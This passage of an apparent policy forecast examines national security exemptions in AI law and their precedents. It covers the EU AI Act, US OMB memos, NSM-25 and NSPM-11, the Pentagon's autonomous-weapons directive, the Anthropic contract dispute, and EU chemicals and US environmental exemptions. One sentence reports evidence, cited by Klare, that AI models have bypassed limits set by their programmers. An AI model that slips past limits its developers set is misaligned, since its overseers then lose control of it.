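New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier developers, and members of Congress have proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. The table below does not classify these five. Classifying each one depends on whether it exempts a developer from a duty because its customer is a security agency, or only lets the developer withhold details from the public. The federal proposals matter more for this forecast because Congress, unlike a state, can bind the Pentagon.

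| Text | Words that set the scope | Who decides first | End date | What applies instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The provider, by stating the system's purpose | None | National law and international law |
| Convention, national security | Related to protecting a state's national security interests | Each state | None | Existing human rights treaties |
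| Convention, defence | Matters relating to national defence | Each state | None | General international law |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Exclusively for national defence or security | The president, by decree | None | No special AI law yet; a defence bill since January 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Lawful activity of the federal government | The developer, when it assesses risks | None | Federal law; the developer's other duties continue |

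Only the convention clearly loosened the exemption's link to security. The Korean text kept that link but let the executive decide what is exempt. The Californian exemption differs so much in form that it is hard to call it a copy. Four texts are too few to establish a trend, but these give little support to the idea that exemptions reliably widen as they spread.

In the EU, South Korea and California, legislators added or enlarged the national security exemption while the text was still a bill, which suggests that exemptions tend to grow before a law is passed. Security agencies may have little left to ask for once a law is in force, so a forecast that looks only for later amendments will miss the stage at which agencies are most successful. The pattern also makes it likely that new AI laws will contain an exemption from the start.

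### Twenty jurisdictions

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It covers places that have no frontier developer but still write rules for AI, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the EU. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers read the original legal texts, along with strategies and official guidance, and recorded provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting.

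Schwab and colleagues left out every defence and national security instrument because they judged that any count would be systematically incomplete. They found that exemptions comparable to the AI Act's "recur across the sample", so separate rules govern security AI. Governments often do not publish those rules, and a researcher cannot tell an unpublished rule from one that does not exist. The team therefore could not record a confirmed absence when a thorough search found no provision, as it did elsewhere in the study.

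This is good evidence that the exemption is common, but not that it is widening, because the study does not report how many of the twenty have an exemption or compare the wording. The twenty are also not independent cases, since the sample includes France and Germany as well as the EU, and the AI Act's exemption applies in all three. The team excluded court rulings, so the data could not show whether judges had stretched or narrowed an exemption.

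Counting exemptions would also overstate their practical effect, because only 22 percent of the provisions recorded in the study are in binding law, and an exemption from voluntary guidance does not free an intelligence service from any legal duty. Four in five of the bodies that govern AI in these places had their mandates before general-purpose AI arrived, and many reporting duties fall under older regimes. When an AI duty rests on an older statute, any security exemption in that statute probably applies too, without anyone drafting a new one. The copying test for this forecast would miss those exemptions because it looks at general AI laws.

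### An antitrust exemption in the defence bill

In the United States, a security exemption could also arrive through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. Most successful federal AI lawmaking since late 2022 has been done through that bill, according to Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. The version that became law in December 2025 is 1,259 pages long. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, say the bill is appealing because it is one of the few "must-pass" bills each year. A provision that could not win a vote on its own can pass as part of it.

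In September 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had earlier secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in that year's defense bill. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies that jointly agreed to hold back a dangerous model might be sued. An exemption could protect such agreements, and Gold notes that the argument over AI safety in Washington had given the effort new significance.

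The proposal would exempt private companies from competition law without removing any military or intelligence use from an AI law, so it is not a security exemption under the definition used here. It matters because the senators chose a defence bill for it. If they could get a competition rule into defence legislation, where it has no obvious place, an exemption for defence AI would fit far more easily. Senators also get this opportunity every year, whereas the EU rarely reopens the AI Act.

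But the same bill can also add duties. The December 2025 version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions, by Basumallik and colleagues' count. Many speed up the military's adoption of AI, while others require the Pentagon to write standards for its own use of AI and set up a steering committee of senior officials on future AI.

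## United States rules for AI in national security agencies

Congress gives the Pentagon some AI duties through its annual defence bills, but most of the rules on how American security agencies use AI come from presidents, the White House budget office and the agencies themselves. These rules need no vote, have no expiry date and stay in force until someone with the same authority signs a replacement. Between 2024 and 2026, the exemption for security systems passed unchanged from one administration to the next, while the safeguards that governed the exempt systems lasted 19 months.

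### The budget office's exemption

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, also sets rules for how federal agencies manage technology. In March 2024, under President Joe Biden, it issued memo M-24-10. The memo required agencies to appoint chief AI officers and apply minimum safeguards, such as testing and monitoring, to AI that affects people's rights or safety. It did not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and some of its other requirements did not apply to intelligence agencies.

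In January 2025, President Donald Trump ordered OMB to revise the memo, and in April OMB replaced it with M-25-21. The new memo merged the rights and safety categories into one, "high-impact AI", and reduced the duties, but it kept the exemption for national security systems. The two administrations disagreed about much of AI policy, so the exemption probably doesn't depend on which party holds the White House.

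Under federal information security law, a system is a national security system if it involves intelligence work, military command or cryptology for national security, forms part of a weapon, is critical to a military or intelligence mission, or handles classified information. An ordinary payroll system does not qualify just because the military runs it.

The exemption therefore depends more on the system than on the agency. If the Department of Homeland Security buys a face-matching program, M-25-21 applies when officers use it to check passports at an airport, but not when an intelligence unit runs a copy on a classified network. Congress set this boundary by statute, so a president cannot change it alone. But each agency decides which of its own systems are exempt, and outsiders rarely see those decisions.

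### The 2024 rules for exempt systems

On 24 October 2024 Biden signed NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. The administration published it with a framework of separate rules for the exempt systems. The framework banned some uses, required extra scrutiny for "high-impact" ones and listed minimum risk-management practices, according to *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a post by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group in Washington.

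The banned uses included tracking people solely because they exercised constitutional rights and inferring a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. Agencies also could not remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Identifying people in real time from biometric data alone, for military or police action, was a high-impact use, allowed if agencies followed the minimum practices. These included assessing the risks, testing the system in realistic conditions and monitoring it afterwards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a practice for a particular system by giving reasons in writing.

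This structure resembled the EU AI Act's bans and high-risk duties, but it had no outside regulator. Like most presidential memoranda, NSM-25 also gave nobody a right to sue, so each agency largely judged its own compliance. Still, the United States had published rules for its exempt systems, whereas the AI Act leaves such rules to each member state.

### What NSPM-11 changed

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which includes the framework. The published bans and minimum practices therefore ended that day, but the policy replacing them was not due for another 90 days.

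The Constitution, the law of war and surveillance statutes still bind the agencies. Under NSPM-11, agency heads must revise their own policies once the new guidance comes out, which implies that existing policies continue until then. It is unclear whether any agency still follows the 2024 practices by choice.

NSPM-11 requires AI for security work to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and requires agencies to test it rigorously. Agencies may not use AI to suppress speech, to build in ideological bias or to carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. The surveillance ban adds little, since the law already forbids unlawful surveillance and the executive decides in the first instance what it has authorised. The 2024 list, by contrast, banned some uses that no general statute forbids, such as inferring emotions.

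The memorandum applies to the "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies that use national security systems "or otherwise serve a national security role". The last phrase is loose. The memorandum's addressees include the Treasury, the Department of Energy and the Department of Homeland Security, and an official could argue that the phrase covers sanctions enforcement or border control.

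This definition enlarges the group of agencies ordered to adopt AI quickly and remove barriers to it, but it does not by itself widen OMB's exemption. The exemption in M-25-21 still depends on whether a system is a national security system. The governance policy that NSPM-11 orders covers only those systems and must match M-25-21 as far as is appropriate. An agency might treat its place in the "enterprise" as a reason to set OMB's rules aside. If official guidance adopted that reading, it would count as widening by interpretation in this forecast. The definition alone does not count, because it predates December 2026 and so belongs to the baseline.

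The contract clause has more immediate force. As far as the law allows, security agencies must end contracts with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company may be able to block the use of an AI system that soldiers depend on, or disable or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency head can make an exception for up to a year where national security requires it, but must report it to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

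That exception, which lets an agency keep buying from a company that restricts how the agency uses AI, expires within a year. It is the only permission in NSPM-11 with an expiry date. Because an agency's permission to use AI has no end date, the time limit works only against limits on that use.

### The September and October deadlines

Four tasks were due on 3 September 2026, 90 days after Trump signed the memorandum. The Pentagon had to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that sets security policy for those systems, had to issue the new governance policy with reporting requirements. The other two tasks were to produce a classified annex and a plan for access to computing power. Tasks due on 3 October included faster purchasing procedures, a joint strategy for managing AI risk and standard testing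 methods.

By early December there was no public sign of a revised directive or of the governance policy. The 2023 version of the directive and the 2024 framework were both public, so the new documents are most likely late, though officials may have circulated them internally. The lack of news about the annex is not evidence of delay, because the annex is classified. It is only weak evidence of delay for the October strategy and testing methods, because White House officials review those before any publication.

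A separate Trump directive re-established the committee in June and made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the national manager for national security systems, according to Edwards (2026) in *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*.

Trump repealed the old rules before the new ones existed, so any delay extends the period with no public government-wide safeguards. If NSM-25 had stayed in force until the new policy came out, the 2024 bans would have continued through any delay. The choice of default mattered as much as it does with a sunset clause, but here the safeguards lapsed.

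### Directive 3000.09 and the rules below it

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human action. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive aimed to reduce failures that could cause unintended attacks, including coding errors, communication breakdowns and enemy hacking. The Pentagon last revised the directive in January 2023.

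The directive permits such weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. A week after NSPM-11, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision. In a passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), Gallego wrote that the current procedures ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a set area, can be shut off and resist enemy manipulation. In his view, weakening them would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.

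In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a Pentagon official responded to the general concern by claiming that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This overstates the policy, because the directive's definition covers weapons that attack without further human involvement. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the last revision as a Pentagon official under Biden, was less worried than Gallego. He told NOTUS that the current text was drafted to adapt to new technology and that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons.

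Lawyers and analysts also differ over how much the update could change. The law firm Crowell & Moring warns clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update could radically alter the American approach to AI in warfare. Tan argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) for modest changes to definitions that people currently read in different ways. No revision has been published, so neither view can be checked against its text.

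AI in weapons is already outside OMB's rules, so even a much looser directive would not widen an exemption as this forecast defines it. It would weaken the rules inside the exempt area, but the forecast's tests do not measure that. People affected by a weapon may care more about those rules than about the exemption's boundary.

AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists a provision requiring the defence secretary to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any waiver of the directive's requirements. The notice must give the reasons for the waiver, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver will last. Congress can use these notices to spot repeated waivers, but notification does not end the waivers.

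Beyond the directive, the Pentagon relies on softer guidance. A 2021 memo lists six principles for responsible AI, including department-wide oversight and real-time monitoring. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

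Most of the ten had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts as of February. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles are based on a memo, not a department instruction. The Pentagon accepted the GAO's two recommendations, on clearer responsibilities and staffing, but had not acted on them by 22 October.

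Officials also expect to make considerable progress without new legislation. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's drone programmes, but a command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. Under a planning memo of 30 November, staff are to discuss the necessary powers with Congress by the end of the year. If no legislation follows, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

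### Anthropic's contract terms

Where public rules set few limits, a supplier can try to set its own by contract. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on the court's opinion.

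In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and the company refused on the 26th. Amodei argued that today's frontier models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though such weapons may one day prove critical to national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, so this part of Amodei's argument was about future uses.

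NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. On 3 March, while the Pentagon was apparently still relying on Claude, Hegseth declared that using it in the department's systems posed a "significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days.

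The department used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which left the Pentagon with one legal basis for excluding Claude. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk under a 2018 procurement security law. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026).

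The dispute suggests that contract terms are a poor substitute for law. A contract binds only the parties to it, and the Pentagon turned to other vendors. Since June, NSPM-11 has also made termination the expected response across the security agencies. Anthropic could still withhold its models, which would hurt the government too. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen for the Council on Foreign Relations, Horowitz asks how the country benefits from losing the technology of one of its leading AI companies. But that leverage lasts only while a company has something its competitors lack.

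Congress passed the 2018 law amid concern about foreign suppliers such as the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. The Pentagon has now used it against an American company after a dispute over terms of use, and a court has accepted this. The power seems to have widened through interpretation, with no change to the statute. This does not count towards the forecast, because the 2018 law is not an AI law and the designation does not exempt anyone from one.

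### The unpublished frontier-model framework

Three days before NSPM-11, Trump signed an executive order on AI security that gives the NSA a role in civilian AI. The agency decides when a model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model". Under the order, developers can voluntarily submit such models to the government before release, in time to repair any flaws. The order also calls for a clearinghouse where government and industry can work together on software vulnerabilities. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), an Arms Control Association article, links the order to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that proved highly skilled at finding flaws in existing code.

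The administration has not published the framework for this review, so outsiders do not know where the threshold lies, what reviewers test for or what happens when they find a serious flaw. The secrecy does companies little harm while the review is voluntary, because they can decline to take part. If Congress or a later order made the review compulsory, developers would have to meet a standard that the public could not examine.

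The unpublished framework could also contain an exemption. A company might build a special version of its model for an intelligence agency, and nobody outside government could tell whether that version goes through the same review. The forecast's tests require a public document, so they would miss such an exemption.

### Fewer guardrails or more caution

EPIC says NSPM-11 removes guardrails. The 2024 framework set out concrete steps for protecting rights, while the new memorandum makes a general commitment to civil liberties but gives agencies little detail on how to meet it. EPIC also objects to the phrase "privacy and civil liberties of American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover noncitizens in the United States.

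Klare thinks the administration is becoming more cautious. Both June directives still push for faster adoption, but they also add testing requirements, a ban on unlawful surveillance and safeguards against relying too heavily on contractors with their own agendas. Klare attributes the change to the dispute with Anthropic and to evidence that AI models have bypassed limits set by their programmers.

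The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they compare NSPM-11 with different policies. EPIC compares it with the Biden rules of October 2024. Klare compares it with Trump's January 2025 AI order, which told officials to end the Biden administration's measures, and with the July 2025 AI Action Plan, which treated AI as a race with China. NSPM-11 has more safeguards than those Trump policies but fewer specific limits than the framework it repealed.

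EPIC's comparison is more useful for the question of exemptions. The testing that Klare cites mainly protects the government from unreliable products, and the contract clause restrains companies. Neither stops an agency from using a reliable system for a purpose that the 2024 framework prohibited. The surveillance clause does restrain agencies, but it prohibits only what is already illegal.

In the piece with Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, Horowitz finds more continuity than change in actual policy, since the Biden and Trump administrations both made commanders responsible for how their forces use AI. But Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI. Nguyen approves of combining speed with safeguards, but notes that Biden's approach relied on a civilian standards body for voluntary tests of frontier models,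 whereas Trump's brings testing inside the security agencies. Nguyen also points out that nobody has settled whether companies, the executive, the courts or Congress decide what counts as lawful use.

Nguyen and Horowitz both want Congress to play a larger role. The Senate's version of the defence bill would bar the military from letting AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons and from using it to track constitutionally protected groups in the United States, according to NOTUS. Those limits resemble two of the bans that ended in June. If enacted, they would stay in force until Congress repealed them.

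## Military exemptions from environmental and chemical law

Governments have tried to widen existing defence exemptions in environmental and chemical law after security shocks. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon asked Congress to relax six environmental laws for the military, and Congress agreed to three of the requests. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission proposed wider defence exemptions in EU chemicals law, and the EU adopted the main changes almost word for word.

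### Six requests from the Pentagon

Several American environmental laws already let officials suspend a requirement at a particular military site. Most of these exemptions had to be in the "paramount interest of the United States" and expired after a year unless officials renewed them (Congressional Research Service, 2007). The Pentagon called this procedure onerous because it ran so many training exercises, and it wanted standing exemptions instead.

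The Defense Department presented its requests for exemptions in 2002 as the Readiness and Range Preservation Initiative. Military officials had complained before the September 11 attacks about "encroachment", their word for the towns, wildlife and regulations that limited training on their ranges. The attacks made Congress more receptive to these existing complaints. This weakens the case as evidence for Higgs's ratchet, because Congress might have granted some of the requests in peacetime too.

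| Law | What the Pentagon wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Migratory Bird Treaty Act | Permission to kill birds unintentionally during training | Granted in the 2003 defence act |
| Marine Mammal Protection Act | A narrower definition of harassing whales, dolphins and seals | Granted in the 2004 defence act |
| Endangered Species Act | No protected "critical habitat" on bases with an approved conservation plan | Granted in the 2004 defence act |
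| Clean Air Act | More time to fit new military activities into state air quality plans | Refused |
| Solid Waste Disposal Act | Munitions on working ranges not to count as waste | Refused |
| CERCLA, the law on cleaning up contaminated sites | Munitions on working ranges not to count as a release of hazardous substances | Refused |

### What Congress granted

The Pentagon could cite recent court defeats in support of two of its successful requests. In March 2002 a federal judge found that the Navy was violating the Migratory Bird Treaty Act by killing birds without a permit during bombing practice on Farallon de Medinilla, an uninhabited island in the western Pacific. Congress passed an exemption before the end of the year. That same year, a federal court in California restricted the Navy's use of a new low-frequency sonar because of the danger to whales.

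The 2004 defence act, which became law in November 2003, loosened marine mammal protections for the military. Harassment had previously included any act of annoyance with the potential to disturb an animal. For military training, a disturbance now counts as harassment only if it is likely to make animals abandon or significantly alter natural behaviour such as feeding or breeding. The defence secretary can also exempt a particular activity from the marine mammal law for up to two years if national defence requires it.

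The change to the Endangered Species Act was more limited. The government may not designate critical habitat on a base if the base's conservation plan benefits the species. Other parts of the act, including the ban on killing protected animals, still apply to the armed forces.

All three changes are still in force. Unlike the emergency powers in later sections, they have no end date, so they have needed no further vote. Congress widened one of them in 2018 by letting the authorisations for military exercises that harm or disturb marine mammals last seven years instead of five.

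The environmental damage seems to have been modest, at least in the early years. The Navy needed an exemption twice in 2006, with minimal effect on the environment, according to FEDweek's *GAO*, a news item on a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. But that is a small sample, and effects on whale populations may take decades to appear.

### Six years of refusals

President George W. Bush's administration asked for the air, waste and clean-up exemptions in every defence proposal for the fiscal years 2003 to 2008. Congress enacted none of them, and the proposal for 2009 left them out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008). In May 2007 the Congressional Research Service reported that a Senate bill had included them when introduced, but that the House Armed Services Committee had left them out of its bill.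 Bush's party controlled both houses from 2003 to 2006, so partisanship does not explain the refusals.

The Pentagon argued that it needed the exemptions to keep its forces ready for combat. Its evidence consisted of anecdotes about delayed or restricted training at certain bases. According to the Congressional Research Service, it had no system for tracking such cases or measuring their effect on readiness. GAO had found in 2002 that the Pentagon's readiness reports did not show how far environmental rules restricted combat training. In February 2003 Christine Todd Whitman, who headed the Environmental Protection Agency in the same administration, told senators that she knew of no training mission that environmental rules were holding up.

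GAO returned to the question in March 2008. *Military Training* found that compliance with environmental laws affected some training, but that the Pentagon had "not made a sound business case" for more exemptions. Until it did, GAO warned, Congress would lack "a sound basis" for judging the requests. FEDweek's headline that environmental compliance does not hinder training overstates this finding. GAO accepted that the rules had drawbacks, but found that the Pentagon had not shown they justified the exemptions it wanted.

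Opponents in Congress worried about human health as well as the environment. Old munitions can leak chemicals into groundwater, and perchlorate, an ingredient of rocket fuel, had already reached drinking water near some military sites. State attorneys general and water suppliers therefore opposed the changes to the waste and clean-up laws. If munitions on a working range were not legally waste, a state would have found it harder to order the military to remove them before contamination spread.

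### EU chemicals law before and after 2026

Three EU chemicals laws already let member states grant defence exemptions. These exemptions apply only if a government decides to use them, whereas the AI Act's exemption applies automatically. The main chemicals law, REACH, requires companies to register the substances they make or import, and it bans or restricts the most dangerous ones. The other two cover the classification, labelling and packaging of chemicals, and biocides, which include disinfectants and wood preservatives.

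| Law | Exemption before | Exemption since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| REACH | "In specific cases" for "certain substances" | Any substances |
| Classification, labelling and packaging | In specific cases, for certain substances and mixtures | Any substances and mixtures, as well as explosive articles |
| Biocides | In specific cases, for certain products | Any biocidal products |

Both versions require an exemption to be "necessary in the interests of defence", but the old wording also limited each exemption to a particular case. For example, a defence ministry might have exempted one banned solvent that a factory used to clean a missile part. The new wording seems to let the ministry exempt a whole family of solvents for all defence production in a single decision.

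The Commission did not propose the same change for a fourth law, on persistent organic pollutants, which are toxic chemicals that remain in the environment for many years. That law implements the Stockholm Convention, which protected the law's bans from the change because a country that accepts the convention's listing of a chemical cannot add its own exemptions. The amended law instead requires officials to consider defence needs before the convention's members decide on a listing. It also lets governments withhold sensitive information from some reports if they still meet their reporting duties under the convention.

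### The Commission's case

In June 2025, more than three years after the invasion of Ukraine, the European Commission proposed a package of laws called the Defence Readiness Omnibus. *Defence Readiness Omnibus* (2025), the communication that introduced the package, argued that the EU had adopted its rules in peacetime and that they did not suit rapid rearmament. It cited intelligence assessments that Russia might be able to test NATO's commitment to mutual defence within three to five years.

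In the chemicals proposal, as reproduced by the Council of the EU, the Commission blamed the wording of the old exemption and member states' reading of it, which it thought was too restrictive. Member states had followed a code of conduct that they had agreed at the European Defence Agency. Many companies and governments also worried about how defence was treated in decisions on chemicals, including in a debate on PFAS, a large group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

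There are good technical reasons to treat defence differently. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) notes that weapons often stay in service for 50 to 60 years, must work in extreme conditions and go through slow certification. Replacing one coating can mean retesting a whole system. Governments rarely used the old exemption, but it is unclear whether the wording stopped them or they seldom needed it. They had also written the code of conduct themselves, so they could have loosened it without changing the law.

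The Commission carried out no impact assessment. It said there was not enough time, because the European Council, made up of the EU's national leaders, had asked for quick action. It also said an assessment was unnecessary because the changes were targeted and there were no relevant alternatives. The proposal took almost 16 months to reach final adoption, which weakens the argument about time. That was long enough to study how often governments had refused exemptions and which weapons had been affected.

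In the staff document, which followed the proposal, officials estimated that the changes to chemicals law would save the defence industry €35.8 million a year in compliance costs. That is about 3 percent of the €1.2 billion they expected simplification to save each year across the whole package. They acknowledged important gaps in the data and relied heavily on internal estimates. They described the change to REACH as a clarification and expected no weakening of environmental standards, although the proposal's stated aim was to "broaden the scope" of the exemptions.

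The officials list complaints about chemicals rules from industry and armed forces but name no weapon that REACH had delayed. They are more concrete about building permits, citing one explosives factory that had waited more than a year and a half to expand. The Commission, like the Pentagon, had a plausible argument about chemicals but little evidence of how large the problem was.

### Parliament's conditions

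The European Parliament's defence, environment and industry committees examined the proposal together. Their December 2025 report, summarised in the Parliament's *Defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* (2025), supported wider exemptions with conditions. A comparison of the negotiating positions, published by the Council of the EU in February 2026, shows that Parliament, the Commission and the member states used the same new wording for the core exemption in REACH and disagreed only about the limits around it.

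Parliament wanted exemptions only where they were "demonstrably necessary and proportionate" to specific defence requirements. Anyone requesting one would have to show that it was essential for maintaining defence capability. But Parliament put this test in a non-binding recital and did not change the binding text, which requires exemptions to be "necessary in the interests of defence". Other recitals called for protecting workers to civilian standards and encouraged governments to monitor soil and water near bases.

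The binding conditions dealt mainly with mixed production. If a substance had both defence and civilian uses, the exemption would cover only the defence uses. But if a company showed that it could not separate the two on one production line, the government could exempt everything the line made, including civilian goods. This extension would not apply to substances in the most serious classes for causing cancer or harming reproduction. Governments would have to review each extension regularly, and the Commission would have to report on the health and environmental effects within five years.

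Another recital called for the Commission to evaluate systematically whether the worsening geopolitical situation still justified the wider exemptions. This was the only condition linking the exemptions to the crisis, though the evaluation would not have ended them.

Negotiators agreed on a text in May 2026. The version the Council of the EU sent to Parliament in June contains none of the binding conditions. Only one recital keeps part of Parliament's test of need. It allows exemptions only where "justified as necessary in the interests of defence", and omits Parliament's words "demonstrably" and "proportionate".

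The effect on mixed production is uncertain. Parliament's rule would have stopped some exemptions from reaching civilian goods but expressly allowed others to. Governments must now decide for themselves whether exempting a shared production line is necessary for defence. The effect of losing the reviews and the five-year report is clearer. Nothing in the chemicals provisions now requires anyone to check whether the wider exemptions are still needed.

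Parliament won one change to the reporting exemption in the pollutants law. The member states wanted the exemption to protect "defence and security interests", but the final article mentions only defence. The difference may be small in chemicals law, but it could matter a great deal in an AI law, because governments can stretch "security" to cover policing.

Parliament approved the package on 16 September 2026, and the member states adopted it on 9 October, the date of the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). The chemicals law is Regulation (EU) 2026/2382 of 21 October, according to *Forsvarsberedskap og tilrettelegging av forsvarsinvesteringer knyttet til farlige stoffer (Omnibus V)* (2026), an entry in Europalov, a Norwegian database of EU law. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 November and entered into force 20 days later.

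The wider exemptions have no end date, although the Commission justified them with the goal of defence readiness by 2030. More changes may follow, as the Commission's staff expect a coming revision of REACH to include defence readiness as an explicit objective.

### Permits that nobody has to grant

Under another regulation in the package, a permit for a defence project, such as a new factory, counts as granted if the environmental or planning authority misses the deadline for a decision. National authorities now have 42 working days to decide, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures* (2026). They can extend the deadline in exceptional cases, including those with environmental or safety risks, but the whole process cannot take longer than 102 working days.

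Parliament supported this rule and proposed a default deadline of 50 working days, according to *Omnibus V* (2026), a briefing from its research service, EPRS. The factory is still subject to environmental law, since the authority can refuse a permit before the deadline. But an understaffed authority could end up approving a plant it never finished examining, which for the company may be much the same as an exemption.

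Civil society criticism of the package extended beyond chemicals. The Good Lobby, a campaign group, warned in *The EU defence omnibus is now law* (2026) of weaker democratic oversight of arms transfers across Europe. It published the piece after negotiators had settled the last file but before the final votes.

### Why some requests failed

Weak evidence alone did not defeat a request for an exemption. Congress relaxed the marine mammal and endangered species laws after GAO published its 2002 finding, and the EU adopted its exemptions without an impact assessment. Poor evidence gave opponents an argument, but it mattered most where they were already strong.

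The kind of harm probably made a difference. Relaxing the wildlife laws put birds and whales at risk, whereas relaxing the air, waste and clean-up laws could have affected the health of people living near bases. Those people had representatives in Congress and water companies that could measure the contamination. Yet the EU widened exemptions from laws that protect human health, so the kind of harm cannot be the whole explanation.

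Another difference is that the Pentagon's proposals would have weakened American states' control over military sites inside their borders. States enforce much of the law on air pollution and waste. The EU's amendment instead gave national governments more discretion, and those governments vote on EU law in the Council. That left Parliament as the main check, and it had already accepted the wider wording.

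Time seems to have mattered less. Congress rejected the air, waste and clean-up requests in the same two years that it granted the others, although the Pentagon's chances may have declined as the 2001 attacks receded. The Pentagon also lost nothing by asking again each year. If it had won a standing exemption even once, its opponents would have needed a new law to remove it.

For AI, the EU case is the closer parallel. Loosening the AI Act's security exemption would also give national governments more freedom, and "exclusively" limits that exemption much as "in specific cases" limited the one in REACH. The pressure to remove the word is weaker, because the AI Act already exempts security uses without any government decision. But if governments did ask to remove it, they might face weaker opposition than there was over American waste law, because people wrongly flagged by a secret system may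 never find out, whereas a water company can test a well for perchlorate.

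## The expiring provisions of the USA PATRIOT Act

Unlike the Pentagon's environmental exemptions, much of the USA PATRIOT Act, the surveillance law that Congress passed after the September 11 attacks, had an end date. Sixteen of its sections were to expire at the end of 2005. Congress made 14 of them permanent when they first came up for renewal. It renewed the other two repeatedly, along with a related power from 2004, and all three lapsed in 2020.

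President George W. Bush signed the act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Only 66 House members and one senator, Russ Feingold, voted against it, according to Reason's *Patriot Act*. The White House conceded the sunset clause, which it had reportedly opposed, according to The Hill's *A beautiful sunset (provision) for NSA surveillance*.

### Three temporary powers

The three powers that Congress kept temporary all came from amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Under FISA, a special court rules on government requests to watch suspected spies and terrorists, usually in secret and after hearing only the government's side.

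Before 2001, the FBI could use FISA to demand records only from transport companies, hotels, storage firms and vehicle rental firms, and it needed specific facts suggesting that the person in the records was a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 extended the power to "any tangible thing" and at first required only a statement that the records were for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation. An agent who wanted a student's library records no longer had to give the court a reason to suspect the student, and the library could not tell the student about the order.

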